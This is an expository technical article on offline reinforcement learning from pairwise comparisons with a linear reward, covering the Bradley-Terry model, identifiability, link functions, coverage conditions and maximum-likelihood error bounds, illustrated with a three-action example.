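# Offline reinforcement learning from pairwise comparisons with a linear reward model

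## The problem: choosing actions from a log of comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. The reward is a number that measures how good an action was, and in the textbook version the program sees it after every action. For many tasks, nobody can supply that number. Someone who reads two answers to the same question can usually pick the better one but may not know whether it deserves a 6 or an 8.

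In offline reinforcement learning from pairwise comparisons, a learner receives a fixed record of choices between two actions, assumes that the choices reflect a hidden reward, and has to decide from the record alone how to act in future. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences between responses. Much of the theory concerns a simplified version in which the hidden reward is a weighted sum of known features.

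### States, actions and a hidden reward

At each decision the learner faces a state, s, and takes one action, a, from those on offer. For a chatbot the state is the user's prompt and the action is a whole response. Every action in every state has a feature vector φ(s,a), a list of d numbers that the learner knows beforehand. The linear reward model is the assumption that the true reward is the inner product of this vector with a second list of d numbers, the reward weights θ*:

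r(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ*⟩

The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The learner does not know the weights θ*, but they are the same in every state, so a comparison in one state also gives information about rewards in other states. Without that assumption, each state would need its own comparisons.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had InstructGPT in mind when they set the problem up this way. OpenAI trained this language model on human rankings and presented it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To get features from such a model, one removes its last layer and uses the output of the layer below. Learning θ* then means fitting a new last layer. This is a simplification, because OpenAI kept training the rest of the network as well,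 so the features changed during the fit.

Everything the learner finds out about θ* comes from the log, which has n entries of the form (sᵢ, aᵢ, a′ᵢ, yᵢ). Entry i holds a state, the two actions that a labeler saw there, and a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the labeler preferred the first action and 0 otherwise. People are not perfectly consistent, so the labels are random. The Bradley-Terry model ties them to the reward:

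P(labeler prefers a to a′ in state s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(s,a) − r(s,a′)]))

The difference in reward between two actions is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. Two actions with equal rewards each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better action a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to derive this formula. One of the simplest, which Good proposed in 1955, assumes that odds multiply, so the odds of x beating z equal the odds of x beating y times the odds of y beating z. This is a strong assumption about people, because it rules out anyone who tends to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. It also makes a log useful beyond the pairs it contains, because it fixes the odds between two actions that no labeler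 has seen together.

The learner's output is a policy π, a rule that names an action for each state. The measure of success is suboptimality, the expected true reward that the policy gives up compared with the best policy π*, which takes the highest-reward action everywhere:

SubOpt(π) = E[ r(s, π*(s)) − r(s, π(s)) ]

The expectation is over the states that the policy will encounter. Chen and Tan, in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), call the same quantity "simple regret". Also central to their paper is the gap, the difference in true reward between the best action in a state and another action there. Badly wrong weight estimates add nothing to suboptimality if the policy still picks the right actions, but a tiny error that swaps the top two actions in a state loses the whole gap between them.

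### A fixed log and a single decision

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline learning as training on a log that is collected once and never added to during training, so the learner tries nothing out until training is over. They accept this restriction because new data can be expensive to collect, as in robotics, or dangerous, as in driving and health care. Comparisons are expensive mostly because people have to spend time judging, and Chen and Tan justify the offline setting on that ground.

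Some related work is offline in a weaker sense. The method in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) starts from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour but selects snippets from it for a human to compare. A learner with a fixed log of labels cannot request more comparisons, even if only a handful involve some action. RLHF projects fall in between. OpenAI's team noted that they could repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining, although most of their comparisons came from early models. A fixed log therefore describes one round of such a project reasonably well, but idealises the project as a whole.

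Zhu and colleagues begin with the contextual bandit, a setting in which the learner sees a state, takes an action and earns a reward, and the action has no effect on the next state. This setting suits chatbots reasonably well, because InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses to the current prompt only, and its training environment presented a random prompt, accepted one response, computed a reward and ended the episode.

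Starting with a single decision also isolates the question of how much a set of binary labels can reveal about a hidden reward. In a task with many steps, a labeler may compare two trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. The learner must then also work out which steps account for the preference, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies when it can.

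### An example with three actions

A small example shows most of the difficulties. It has one state, so the policy is a single choice among actions A, B and C. The true weights are θ* = (1.0, 0.8).

| Action | Feature vector | True reward | Gap to the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The best action is A. A policy that takes C has suboptimality 0.2, and one that takes B has suboptimality 1.0. The learner knows only the first two columns of the table.

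The log has 1,000 entries. Labelers compared A with B 900 times and chose A in 658 of them. They compared C with B 100 times and chose C in 75. Nobody compared A with C.

Under the Bradley-Terry model with the true weights, A has a 73.1% chance of beating B, so 658 wins in 900 is almost exactly the expected number. C has a 69.0% chance of beating B, so it has won about six more comparisons than expected. A difference that large is common by chance, since the standard deviation for 100 such comparisons is about 4.6 wins. If A and C were compared directly, A would win 55% of the time. The learner can't check any of this and has to choose among the three using only the log, which contains nine times as many observations of A as of C.

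Lopsided logs like this one are not unusual. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) analyzes a taste test of four versions of a product in which judges made 372 comparisons, 140 of them between one pair of versions and none between another. The analysis still works if the design is connected, meaning that the items can't be split into two groups with no comparisons between them. In the example, B connects A and C.

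### The same problem with scores

Suppose now that the labelers had given scores. An entry of the log becomes (sᵢ, aᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is a number equal to the true reward of the action plus noise that averages out to zero. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, study exactly this problem, with the same linear reward, a fixed log and the same measure of suboptimality. The natural estimate of the weights is ordinary linear regression. It picks the θ that makes the sum of squared errors

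Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨φ(sᵢ,aᵢ), θ⟩)²

as small as possible. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors in the log and y is the list of scores, the answer is θ̂ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy, provided that the inverse exists.

Each entry in the score log contains one action, while a comparison contains two. This difference disappears if the labeler scores both actions of a pair and we subtract one score from the other. The result is a noisy measurement of r(s,a) − r(s,a′), which we can regress on the feature difference φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′). The two logs then contain the same states and pairs and differ only in their labels. In the three-action example, the score log would contain 900 noisy measurements of 1.0 and 100 of 0.8, instead of 658 wins and 75 wins.

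Suppose that the labeler privately gives each of the two actions a noisy score and reports only which score is larger, so that the comparison keeps only the sign of the difference. If the noise follows an extreme-value distribution of the right scale (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model maxima), the reports obey the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Hamilton and colleagues trace this result to the 1960s. If the noise is normally distributed, the reports follow an older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In practice the two models usually fit data about equally well.

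Bradley quantifies that loss for classical experiments. When measured scores are available and satisfy the usual assumptions, paired comparisons have a large-sample efficiency of 2/π relative to the scores, or about 64%. An experimenter would therefore need roughly 1.6 times as many comparisons as scores to reach the same precision. Bradley did not see this as a reason to abandon comparisons, because people mostly use them where no measuring scale exists. Comparisons also need a different estimator, since regression requires numerical scores. The usual choice is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

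### Where the problem came from

According to Hamilton and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first wrote down the statistical model in 1928, to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley came to it from sensory testing, where experimenters want to know which food tastes better. Comparing samples in pairs suits this work because taste has no natural unit and judges tire if they have to consider many samples at once.

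An example from the 1952 paper is still relevant to RLHF. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, making fifteen comparisons each. The first judge preferred diet 1 in one of the ten comparisons that included it, and the second preferred it in seven of ten. The diets looked much alike when Bradley and Terry pooled the two sets of labels, but the judges had strong and opposite tastes, and no single hidden reward describes them both.

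The linear reward model also has a precursor in this literature. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley-Terry model* credits A. Springall with a 1973 version in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of known variables. This is the same assumption in different vocabulary, except that the items do not depend on a state.

Computer scientists took up comparisons as a problem of sequential choice in 2009, when Yue, Broder and colleagues published *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. The paper considers how a search engine can find the best of several ways to rank results. Users' clicks on a mixture of two rankings show which one they prefer, although users don't score either. The system picks two candidates, observes a noisy winner, and picks again. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the large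 literature on "dueling bandits" that followed.

In the latest work in that line, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) proved that a learner can do as well statistically with Bradley-Terry labels as with direct observations of reward, at least in the leading term of their bound. Their algorithm chooses its own pairs and gives extra weight to those whose reward difference is still uncertain. In the three-action example, it could compare A with C directly until it was clear which is better. The guarantee depends on choosing the pairs, so it does not carry over to a log that has already been collected.

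Learning from fixed data has a separate history. Levine and colleagues note that researchers studied it in the 2000s as "batch" reinforcement learning, and interest grew again once deep networks made large datasets valuable. This work nearly always assumed that the log contained numerical rewards. Its main theoretical tool became pessimism, or judging each policy by the least favourable weights that still fit the log.

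InstructGPT motivated work that combines these strands. Its labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split every ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. They then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. As in the Bradley-Terry model, they treated the difference between two outputs as the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. The pairs from one ranking were highly correlated, and when the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs for a prompt together. Theory that treats every comparison in the log as an independent observation does not account for this correlation.

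Zhu and colleagues formulated the procedure as a mathematical problem the following year. They took the form of the log from InstructGPT, a bound on the estimation error from work on dueling bandits, and pessimism from offline reinforcement learning. Chen and Tan keep essentially the same setting but study how fast suboptimality falls on a particular problem, whereas Zhu and colleagues studied the worst case.

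### What counts as evidence

Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from proofs. A proof can establish how quickly suboptimality falls as the log grows, for every problem that satisfies the assumptions, and sometimes that no method could do better. But proofs usually leave constants unspecified, and these can be large. Partly for this reason, researchers also run experiments in which they choose θ* and generate the labels from it, so they can compute the learned policy's suboptimality exactly.

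We need studies of people rating and comparing actions, rather than proofs or simulations, to establish whether people compare as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and whether their ratings would have worked better. The answers affect whether comparisons have a provable advantage over ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a rater who ranks actions correctly on average but distorts the scale, for instance by reporting the square of the true reward. Comparisons had the better guarantee when the ratings were extremely distorted and the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model. This provable advantage disappeared when the comparisons could be equally distorted.

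## What a comparison reveals and what a score reveals

If the log were infinitely long, a learner could find an action's reward exactly by averaging its scores. With comparisons of two actions, it could find only the exact probability that one beats the other. How much it could infer about the rewards from that probability depends on the noise in the labels and the features of the actions in the log.

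### Rewards up to a constant

If every action in a state became 10 points better, all the scores there would rise by 10, but the probabilities of the comparison outcomes would stay the same. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference r(s,a) − r(s,a′), so the 10 cancels. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Comparisons within a state identify its rewards only up to an added constant.

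Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. Not knowing this constant does no harm in a single decision, because it changes neither the best action nor the gaps between actions, but it can do harm in multi-step tasks whose episodes vary in length. Comparisons of whole trajectories have the same limitation. A bound in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* controls only the variance of the error in the estimated total reward, which is zero when the error is the same for every trajectory.

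In the linear model, the constant can appear as a weight that has no effect on the labels. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose feature vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both actions, as prompt length would be for two responses to the same prompt. It cancels from the feature difference, (0, 1), so comparisons determine only the second weight. Scores for both actions would determine both weights, but the second is enough to choose between the actions.

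Zhu and colleagues make the answer unique by requiring the weights to sum to zero. This loses no generality when each action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, because adding a constant to every weight then adds the same constant to every reward. With other features the requirement does restrict the model, and the weights (1.0, 0.8) in the three-action example violate it. Chen and Tan simulated a task with five weights, all equal to 1, and had to add a sixth feature that was always zero, with a weight of −5, before they could run Zhu's method.

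Because all states share the same weights, labels from one state can also be informative about another. For example, a second state might have no labels and two actions, D with features (2, 1) and E with features (1, 2). Their feature difference is (1, −1), the same as the difference between A and C in the first state, so learning that A is better than C by 0.2 also establishes that D is better than E by 0.2. If the second state's only nonzero features were ones that are zero in every other state, labels from the first state would not help.

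The linear model gives D a reward of 2 × 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.8, but comparisons within states can't confirm that level. If every action in the second state were 10 points better than the model implies, those comparisons would look the same. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to comparisons of actions from different states. Such comparisons would expose the error.

### Why noise helps

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an action whose reward is higher by 1.0 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 0.5 wins 62%. With enough labels, the learner can estimate the reward gap from the log-odds of winning. If labelers always picked the better action, it would win every time in both cases, and the learner could infer only which action is better.

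In the three-action example, the learner needs that information to rank A above C. The log-odds of A and C against B are 1.0 and 0.8, so A is better than C by 0.2. If labelers never made mistakes, they would always choose A over B and C over B, and the learner would have to guess between A and C.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for multi-step tasks without a linear model. If the noise follows the logistic formula, comparisons of all possible trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible step. Some of the fragments are empty, and comparing a step with an empty fragment fixes the constant. Noiseless comparisons of the same fragments never determine the scale of the reward, and in some tasks any change to the reward that preserves the order and the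 zero point leaves the comparisons the same. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy labels relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

Knowing only the order of the actions is often enough to find the best policy. It is enough if, for each state, the logged comparisons establish that one action beats all the others, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and if the policy can choose that action in every state. Linear features can relax the first requirement, because each error-free label rules out half of the possible directions for θ, and labels on many different pairs narrow the direction down. The length of θ stays unknown, but doubling all the weights doesn't change which actions are best.

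When actions have uncertain outcomes and labelers compare the outcomes, a ranking is not enough to identify the better action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a choice between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble with even chances of a win and a loss of 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is better. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. Infallible labelers would rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases. Bradley-Terry noise would distinguish the cases in principle, because the safe outcome would beat the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9, but few logs are long enough to show the difference.

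A limited choice of policies causes a similar difficulty. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that uses only the order of responses can always pick the best policy from a restricted set. The proof uses two people who agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. If a small model can improve on only one kind of prompt, the two people would want different models because they value the improvements differently.

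### Why the link function matters

To turn a win rate into a reward difference, the learner has to know the link function, which maps reward differences to probabilities of winning. In the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic function. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, assume that the link is known and that its slope is at least some positive number α over the range of possible differences. They justify the assumption with two small examples in which the best policy cannot be determined without it.

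Both examples have a starting state with two actions, a and b, and three possible outcomes, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Labelers compare outcomes. Action a leads to s₁ or s₃ at random, while action b always leads to s₂.

One example (their Lemma 3) drops the condition on the slope. The link is a step, so the better outcome wins with probability 1. Here s₁ beats s₂, and both beat s₃. Action a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability. The rewards (0.5, 0, −1) fit these labels perfectly and give action a an expected reward of −0.25, so b is best. The rewards (1, 0, −0.5) fit them equally well but give action a an expected reward of 0.25, so a is best. The gamble of Knox and colleagues raises the same difficulty.

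The other example (Lemma 2) has noisy labels but an unknown link. Outcome s₁ beats s₂ with probability 0.7, s₂ beats s₃ with probability 0.8, and s₁ beats s₃ with probability 0.903. The link is one of two candidates. One is the logistic function. The other, for positive differences, is a bent line that starts at one half, rises with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and has slope 0.516 from there on. Each candidate reproduces all three probabilities, but with different rewards:

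| | Reward under the logistic link | Reward under the bent line |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome s₁ | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Outcome s₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome s₃ | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Action a (61% s₁, 39% s₃) | −0.024 | 0.005 |
| Action b (always s₂) | 0 | 0 |

Action b is best under the logistic link, and action a is best under the bent line. The printed proof mistakenly gives s₁ a probability of 39% and s₃ 61%, which makes b best under both links. Swapping the two numbers, as in the table, corrects the proof.

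The example also works for a single decision with linear features, where each outcome has its own feature. Let a be an action that appears in no comparison and has features (0.61, 0, 0.39). Its advantage over b is 0.61(s₁ − s₂) − 0.39(s₂ − s₃). To find the sign, the learner needs the relative sizes of the two differences, which depend on the link.

It is less clear how often an unknown link would matter in practice. A wrong choice in the example loses at most 0.024, and a log with more outcomes would rule out more candidate links, because the differences have to add up consistently across all the pairs. Some choices don't depend on the link. In the three-action example, A beats B more often than C does, so A is better than C under any strictly increasing link. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) assumes only that the link is strictly increasing and that it treats the two sides of a comparison alike, but its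 learner can collect new comparisons.

The amount of noise may be unknown too. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model with normally distributed noise in which each response has its own noise level. Doubling all the rewards and all the noise levels changes no win probability, so comparisons don't determine the reward's scale, just as they don't determine the constant added to it. Neither affects which action is best. Fang and colleagues recover both by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, in effect a very coarse score, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds give two equations for the response's average reward and its noise level.

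### How much one label is worth

For logs of finite length, it also matters how precisely each kind of label measures a difference. Suppose that labelers compare the same pair n times and that the better action wins with probability p. Its share of the wins has variance p(1−p)/n. The learner converts this share into a reward difference by taking the log-odds, a function whose slope at p is 1/(p(1−p)). Multiplying the variance by the square of the slope gives, for large n,

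variance of the estimated difference ≈ 1 / (n p(1−p))

Suppose labelers instead give n scores, half to each action, with noise of variance 1. Each action's average score has variance 2/n, so the difference between the averages has variance 4/n, whatever the gap between the actions' rewards.

| Gap | Better action wins | Variance from n comparisons | Variance from n scores | Worse action wins at least 3 of 5 |
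|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4/n | 4/n | (no worse action) |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.3/n | 4/n | 28% |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1/n | 4/n | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 22/n | 4/n | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150/n | 4/n | 0.0003% |

Comparisons are nearly as informative as these scores when the gap is small, but they measure large gaps very badly. The worse action wins about one comparison in 150 at a gap of 5 and about one in 400 at a gap of 6. To distinguish the two gaps, the learner has to count these rare wins, and most comparisons don't produce one.

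Two actions with a large gap between them are nonetheless easy to order, as the last column shows. The learner only needs to see which one wins more often, and at a gap of 5 a handful of labels is enough. Chen and Tan show that in a problem with only two actions, choosing the more frequent winner has an expected loss of at most exp(−C·n·gap²) for some constant C, a bound that shrinks as the gap grows.

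Precision matters again when the learner has to combine pairs. In the three-action example, the learner estimates the difference between A and C from comparisons of each with B. To reduce the standard deviation of that estimate to 0.1, half the true gap, the learner would need about 1,000 comparisons of each action with B. If B were so bad that A beat it by 5.0 and C beat it by 4.8, the learner would need about 27,000 of each. About 400 direct comparisons of A with C would give the same precision. A log full of comparisons against much worse alternatives may therefore contain little information about which of the good actions is best.

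Comparisons and scores tie at a gap of zero because of the choice of units. If the scores had twice the standard deviation, their variance would be 16/n, and comparisons would have the lower variance at small gaps. Bradley's figure of 64% applies when both kinds of label come from the same normally distributed noise.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) compares the two formats more generally. It proves that the best possible estimator's error on the hardest problem scales in the same way for scores and comparisons as the number of labels and the number of items grow. Which format is better depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the rewards. The noise levels have to be measured by collecting labels from people. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found in several tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk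 that comparisons were less noisy than scores and usually faster to collect, though each typically carried less information. A systematic bias in people's scores would be a separate problem, because averaging doesn't remove it.

### What the log has to contain

Adding more labels doesn't help if the log contains the wrong pairs. Chen and Tan require the problem to be consistent, which means that for every state and every two actions in it, the feature difference φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′) lies in the span of the logged differences, so that it is a sum of multiples of them. The logged differences may come from any state. When every action has its own feature, the condition reduces to Bradley's requirement of a connected design, applied within each state.

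They then prove that for any problem that fails this condition, there is a second problem, differing only in its reward weights, such that no algorithm can do well on both. Every algorithm's expected suboptimality, summed over the two problems, stays above some positive number however long the log becomes.

The proof constructs the second problem from the first. If any difference lies outside the span of the logged differences, then so does the difference between the best action in some state and one of its rivals. Some vector z is therefore perpendicular to every logged difference but not to this one. Adding z to θ* changes no win probability in the log. Chen and Tan choose the length and sign of z so that the rival becomes better than the original best action by exactly as much as it was worse before. Logs from the two problems then follow the same distribution, so the algorithm behaves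 identically on both and must lose reward on at least one.

The three-action example shows this if we remove the 100 comparisons of C with B. The only logged difference is then (1, 0), and the difference between A and C, (1, −1), is not a multiple of it. Adding z = (0, 0.4) changes the weights from (1.0, 0.8) to (1.0, 1.2), which makes C better than A by 0.2. A beats B 73.1% of the time in both problems, and the log contains no other comparisons. An algorithm that always outputs A is right by luck in the first problem and loses 0.2 in the second. Only outside knowledge, such as a known upper limit on rewards that rules out 1.2, could distinguish the two problems.

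The feature-difference matrix Σ summarises which directions of θ a log covers. It is the average, over the log, of each feature difference multiplied by its own transpose:

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢδᵢᵀ, where δᵢ = φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) − φ(sᵢ,a′ᵢ)

A change z in the weights leaves all the win probabilities in the log unchanged exactly when Σz = 0. For the example's full log, Σ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so the log covers both weights, but the second much less well. Theorists sometimes assume that different weights imply different preferences. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that this assumption is about the model, and that a finite log can still fail to cover some directions.

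A score measures ⟨φ(s,a), θ*⟩, so by the same argument the needed differences must lie in the span of the logged feature vectors themselves. If labelers score both actions of every pair, this condition is easier to meet than the one for comparisons, because a learner can subtract any logged feature vector from any other. For example, suppose four actions each have their own feature, and the log pairs the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Scores for all four would show whether the winner of one pair is better than the winner of the other, because they share a scale, but comparisons within the pairs would not.

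### Running reward-based algorithms on comparisons

Comparisons can leave more about the reward undetermined than scores do, but a learner that can request comparisons as it learns loses little. Wang and colleagues proved this by building a "preference-to-reward interface" between the labelers and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards.

The interface records one reference trajectory and keeps the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set give roughly the same difference between its reward and the reference's. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the labelers. Otherwise, it has labelers compare the two trajectories many times, converts the win rate into a reward difference through the known link, and removes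 the functions that no longer fit. The missing constant doesn't matter because every reward is relative to the same reference.

The algorithm then needs exactly as many trials in its environment as it would with true rewards, provided that it tolerates small errors in them. With d linear features, the number of comparisons grows roughly as d²/(α²g²), where g is the error that the algorithm tolerates and α is the smallest slope of the link, and does not grow with the number of trials. The number of comparisons is therefore modest if reward differences are small, but α falls quickly as they grow. For the logistic link, α is about 0.2 at a difference of 1 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so 1/α² rises from 26 to more than 22,000. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could avoid much of this increase.

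Wang and colleagues' conclusion that learning from preferences may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning depends on new queries. The interface chooses which trajectories to compare, pairs each with the same reference, and repeats the comparison until the answer is precise. They also considered learning the whole reward function beforehand, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but objected that without a good existing dataset, collecting suitable comparisons is at least as hard as the original learning problem. An offline learner has only the existing dataset. If the reward functions that fit the three-action log differ on the value of C, the interface would request more comparisons of C with B, whereas the offline learner has to choose using the 100 comparisons it has.

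## Proofs about estimating the reward weights

An offline learner usually starts by estimating the reward weights from the logged comparisons. Most of the theory concerns the maximum likelihood estimate, which is easy to compute because under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward it is an ordinary logistic regression. Bounding the estimate's distance from θ* after n comparisons is harder.

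### Logistic regression on feature differences

As before, δᵢ is the feature difference in entry i of the log. If σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, the model gives label 1 the probability pᵢ = σ(⟨θ, δᵢ⟩). Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels, taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and dividing by n gives the loss:

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The estimate θ̂ is the θ that makes this loss smallest. A statistics package can find it by running a logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs and no intercept. (An intercept would represent a habit of preferring whichever action came first.)

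The gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are

∇ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) δᵢ

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ

The Hessian is the feature-difference matrix Σ with the term for comparison i weighted by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The weight is 1/4 when the two actions are evenly matched and close to zero when one almost always wins. Because no weight is negative, the loss is convex, so a descent algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

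The loss may have more than one minimizer, or none. If the log doesn't cover some direction of θ, the loss is flat in that direction. If A had won all 900 of its comparisons with B, the loss would keep falling as the first weight grew, and the estimate would be infinite. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by searching only among weight vectors of length at most a constant B, and they assume that θ* is one of them.

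In the three-action example, the feature differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each weight has its own regression. The estimates are the log-odds of the observed wins, log(658/242) = 1.00 and log(75/25) = 1.10. The standard errors from the Hessian are 1/√(900 × 0.73 × 0.27) = 0.075 for the first weight and 1/√(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.23 for the second. The true weights are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second estimate is 1.3 standard errors too high, which is unremarkable. This error is still large enough to rank C above A, so a greedy policy would choose the wrong action.

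### A bound on the error

Standard errors like these are approximations for long logs. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues holds for a log of any length. If Σ has an inverse, then with probability at least 1 − η,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ c √( (d + log(1/η)) / (γ² n) )

Here η is the chance of failure we are willing to accept, c is a constant that the lemma leaves unspecified, and γ measures the curvature of the loss.

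The norm on the left is ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). Its square is the average of ⟨v, δᵢ⟩² over the log, so the lemma limits the typical error in the estimated reward differences for the pairs that labelers compared. It can permit large errors for other pairs. In the example, the squared norm is 0.9v₁² + 0.1v₂², so a norm of 0.1 allows an error of 0.11 in the first weight or 0.32 in the second. If only one entry in 10,000 had involved C, the same norm would allow an error of 10 in C's reward.

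The proof has two parts. The first finds a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. If no feature vector is longer than L, no feature difference is longer than 2L, and the reward difference in any entry lies between −2LB and 2LB. Over that range, p(1 − p) is never less than

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB))

The Hessian is therefore at least γΣ for all the permitted weights. Writing Δ for the error θ̂ − θ*, a Taylor expansion around θ* gives

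ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩ + (γ/2) ‖Δ‖²_Σ

Since θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) is no larger than ℓ(θ*). Cancelling these terms and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality leaves

‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ) ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_Σ⁻¹

where the norm on the right uses the inverse of Σ.

The second part shows that the gradient at θ* is small. At the true weights, each yᵢ − pᵢ is pure label noise, with mean zero and absolute value at most 1. These terms are independent across entries in the log. The norm measures only the part of this noise that a change in the d weights could reproduce. By a standard concentration inequality, the squared norm is below a constant times (d + log(1/η))/n with probability at least 1 − η. Substituting this bound into the previous line gives the lemma.

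When Σ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to it. This adds λB² under the square root in the bound, and the rate stays the same if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also note that an argument like the one in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that the bound's dependence on d and n can't be improved in general, though this doesn't cover its dependence on γ.

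### The same bound for scores

For scores, the learner minimises half the average squared error, whose Hessian is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the feature vector of the scored action. There are no weights in front of the terms, so the curvature is the same everywhere. With 1 in place of γ, the same two-part proof gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ c τ √( (d + log(1/η)) / n )

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise in the scores, provided that extreme noise is no more common than under a normal distribution. Σ is now the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. If the labelers score both actions and the learner regresses the difference between the scores on δᵢ, it is the same Σ as for comparisons.

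Replacing comparisons with scores therefore removes γ from the bound but doesn't fix poor coverage. Suppose labelers in the example scored both actions in every pair, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each score. Regression on the score differences would give standard errors of 0.047 and 0.14 for the two weights, instead of 0.075 and 0.23. The second weight would still be three times as uncertain as the first, because the log contains only a ninth as many pairs with C as with A.

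### The price of a large reward range

The constant γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow. The same slope appears as α in Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons for their interface. The squared error in Lemma 3.1 is proportional to 1/γ², so the number of comparisons that the lemma requires for a given precision is also proportional to 1/γ².

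| Largest reward difference | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

The paper is inconsistent about the exponent. The statement of Lemma 3.1 has LB, but its proof has 2LB, as do the later theorems on rankings split into pairs and on nonlinear rewards. The proof needs 2LB because two feature vectors of length L that point in opposite directions differ by a vector of length 2L, so their rewards can differ by 2LB. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the factor 1/γ² as exp(4BR), where R is their name for L. That agrees with 2LB, since 1/γ² is roughly the square of exp(2LB). With LB = 5, the factor is 22,600 in the printed lemma and 485 million in the corrected one.

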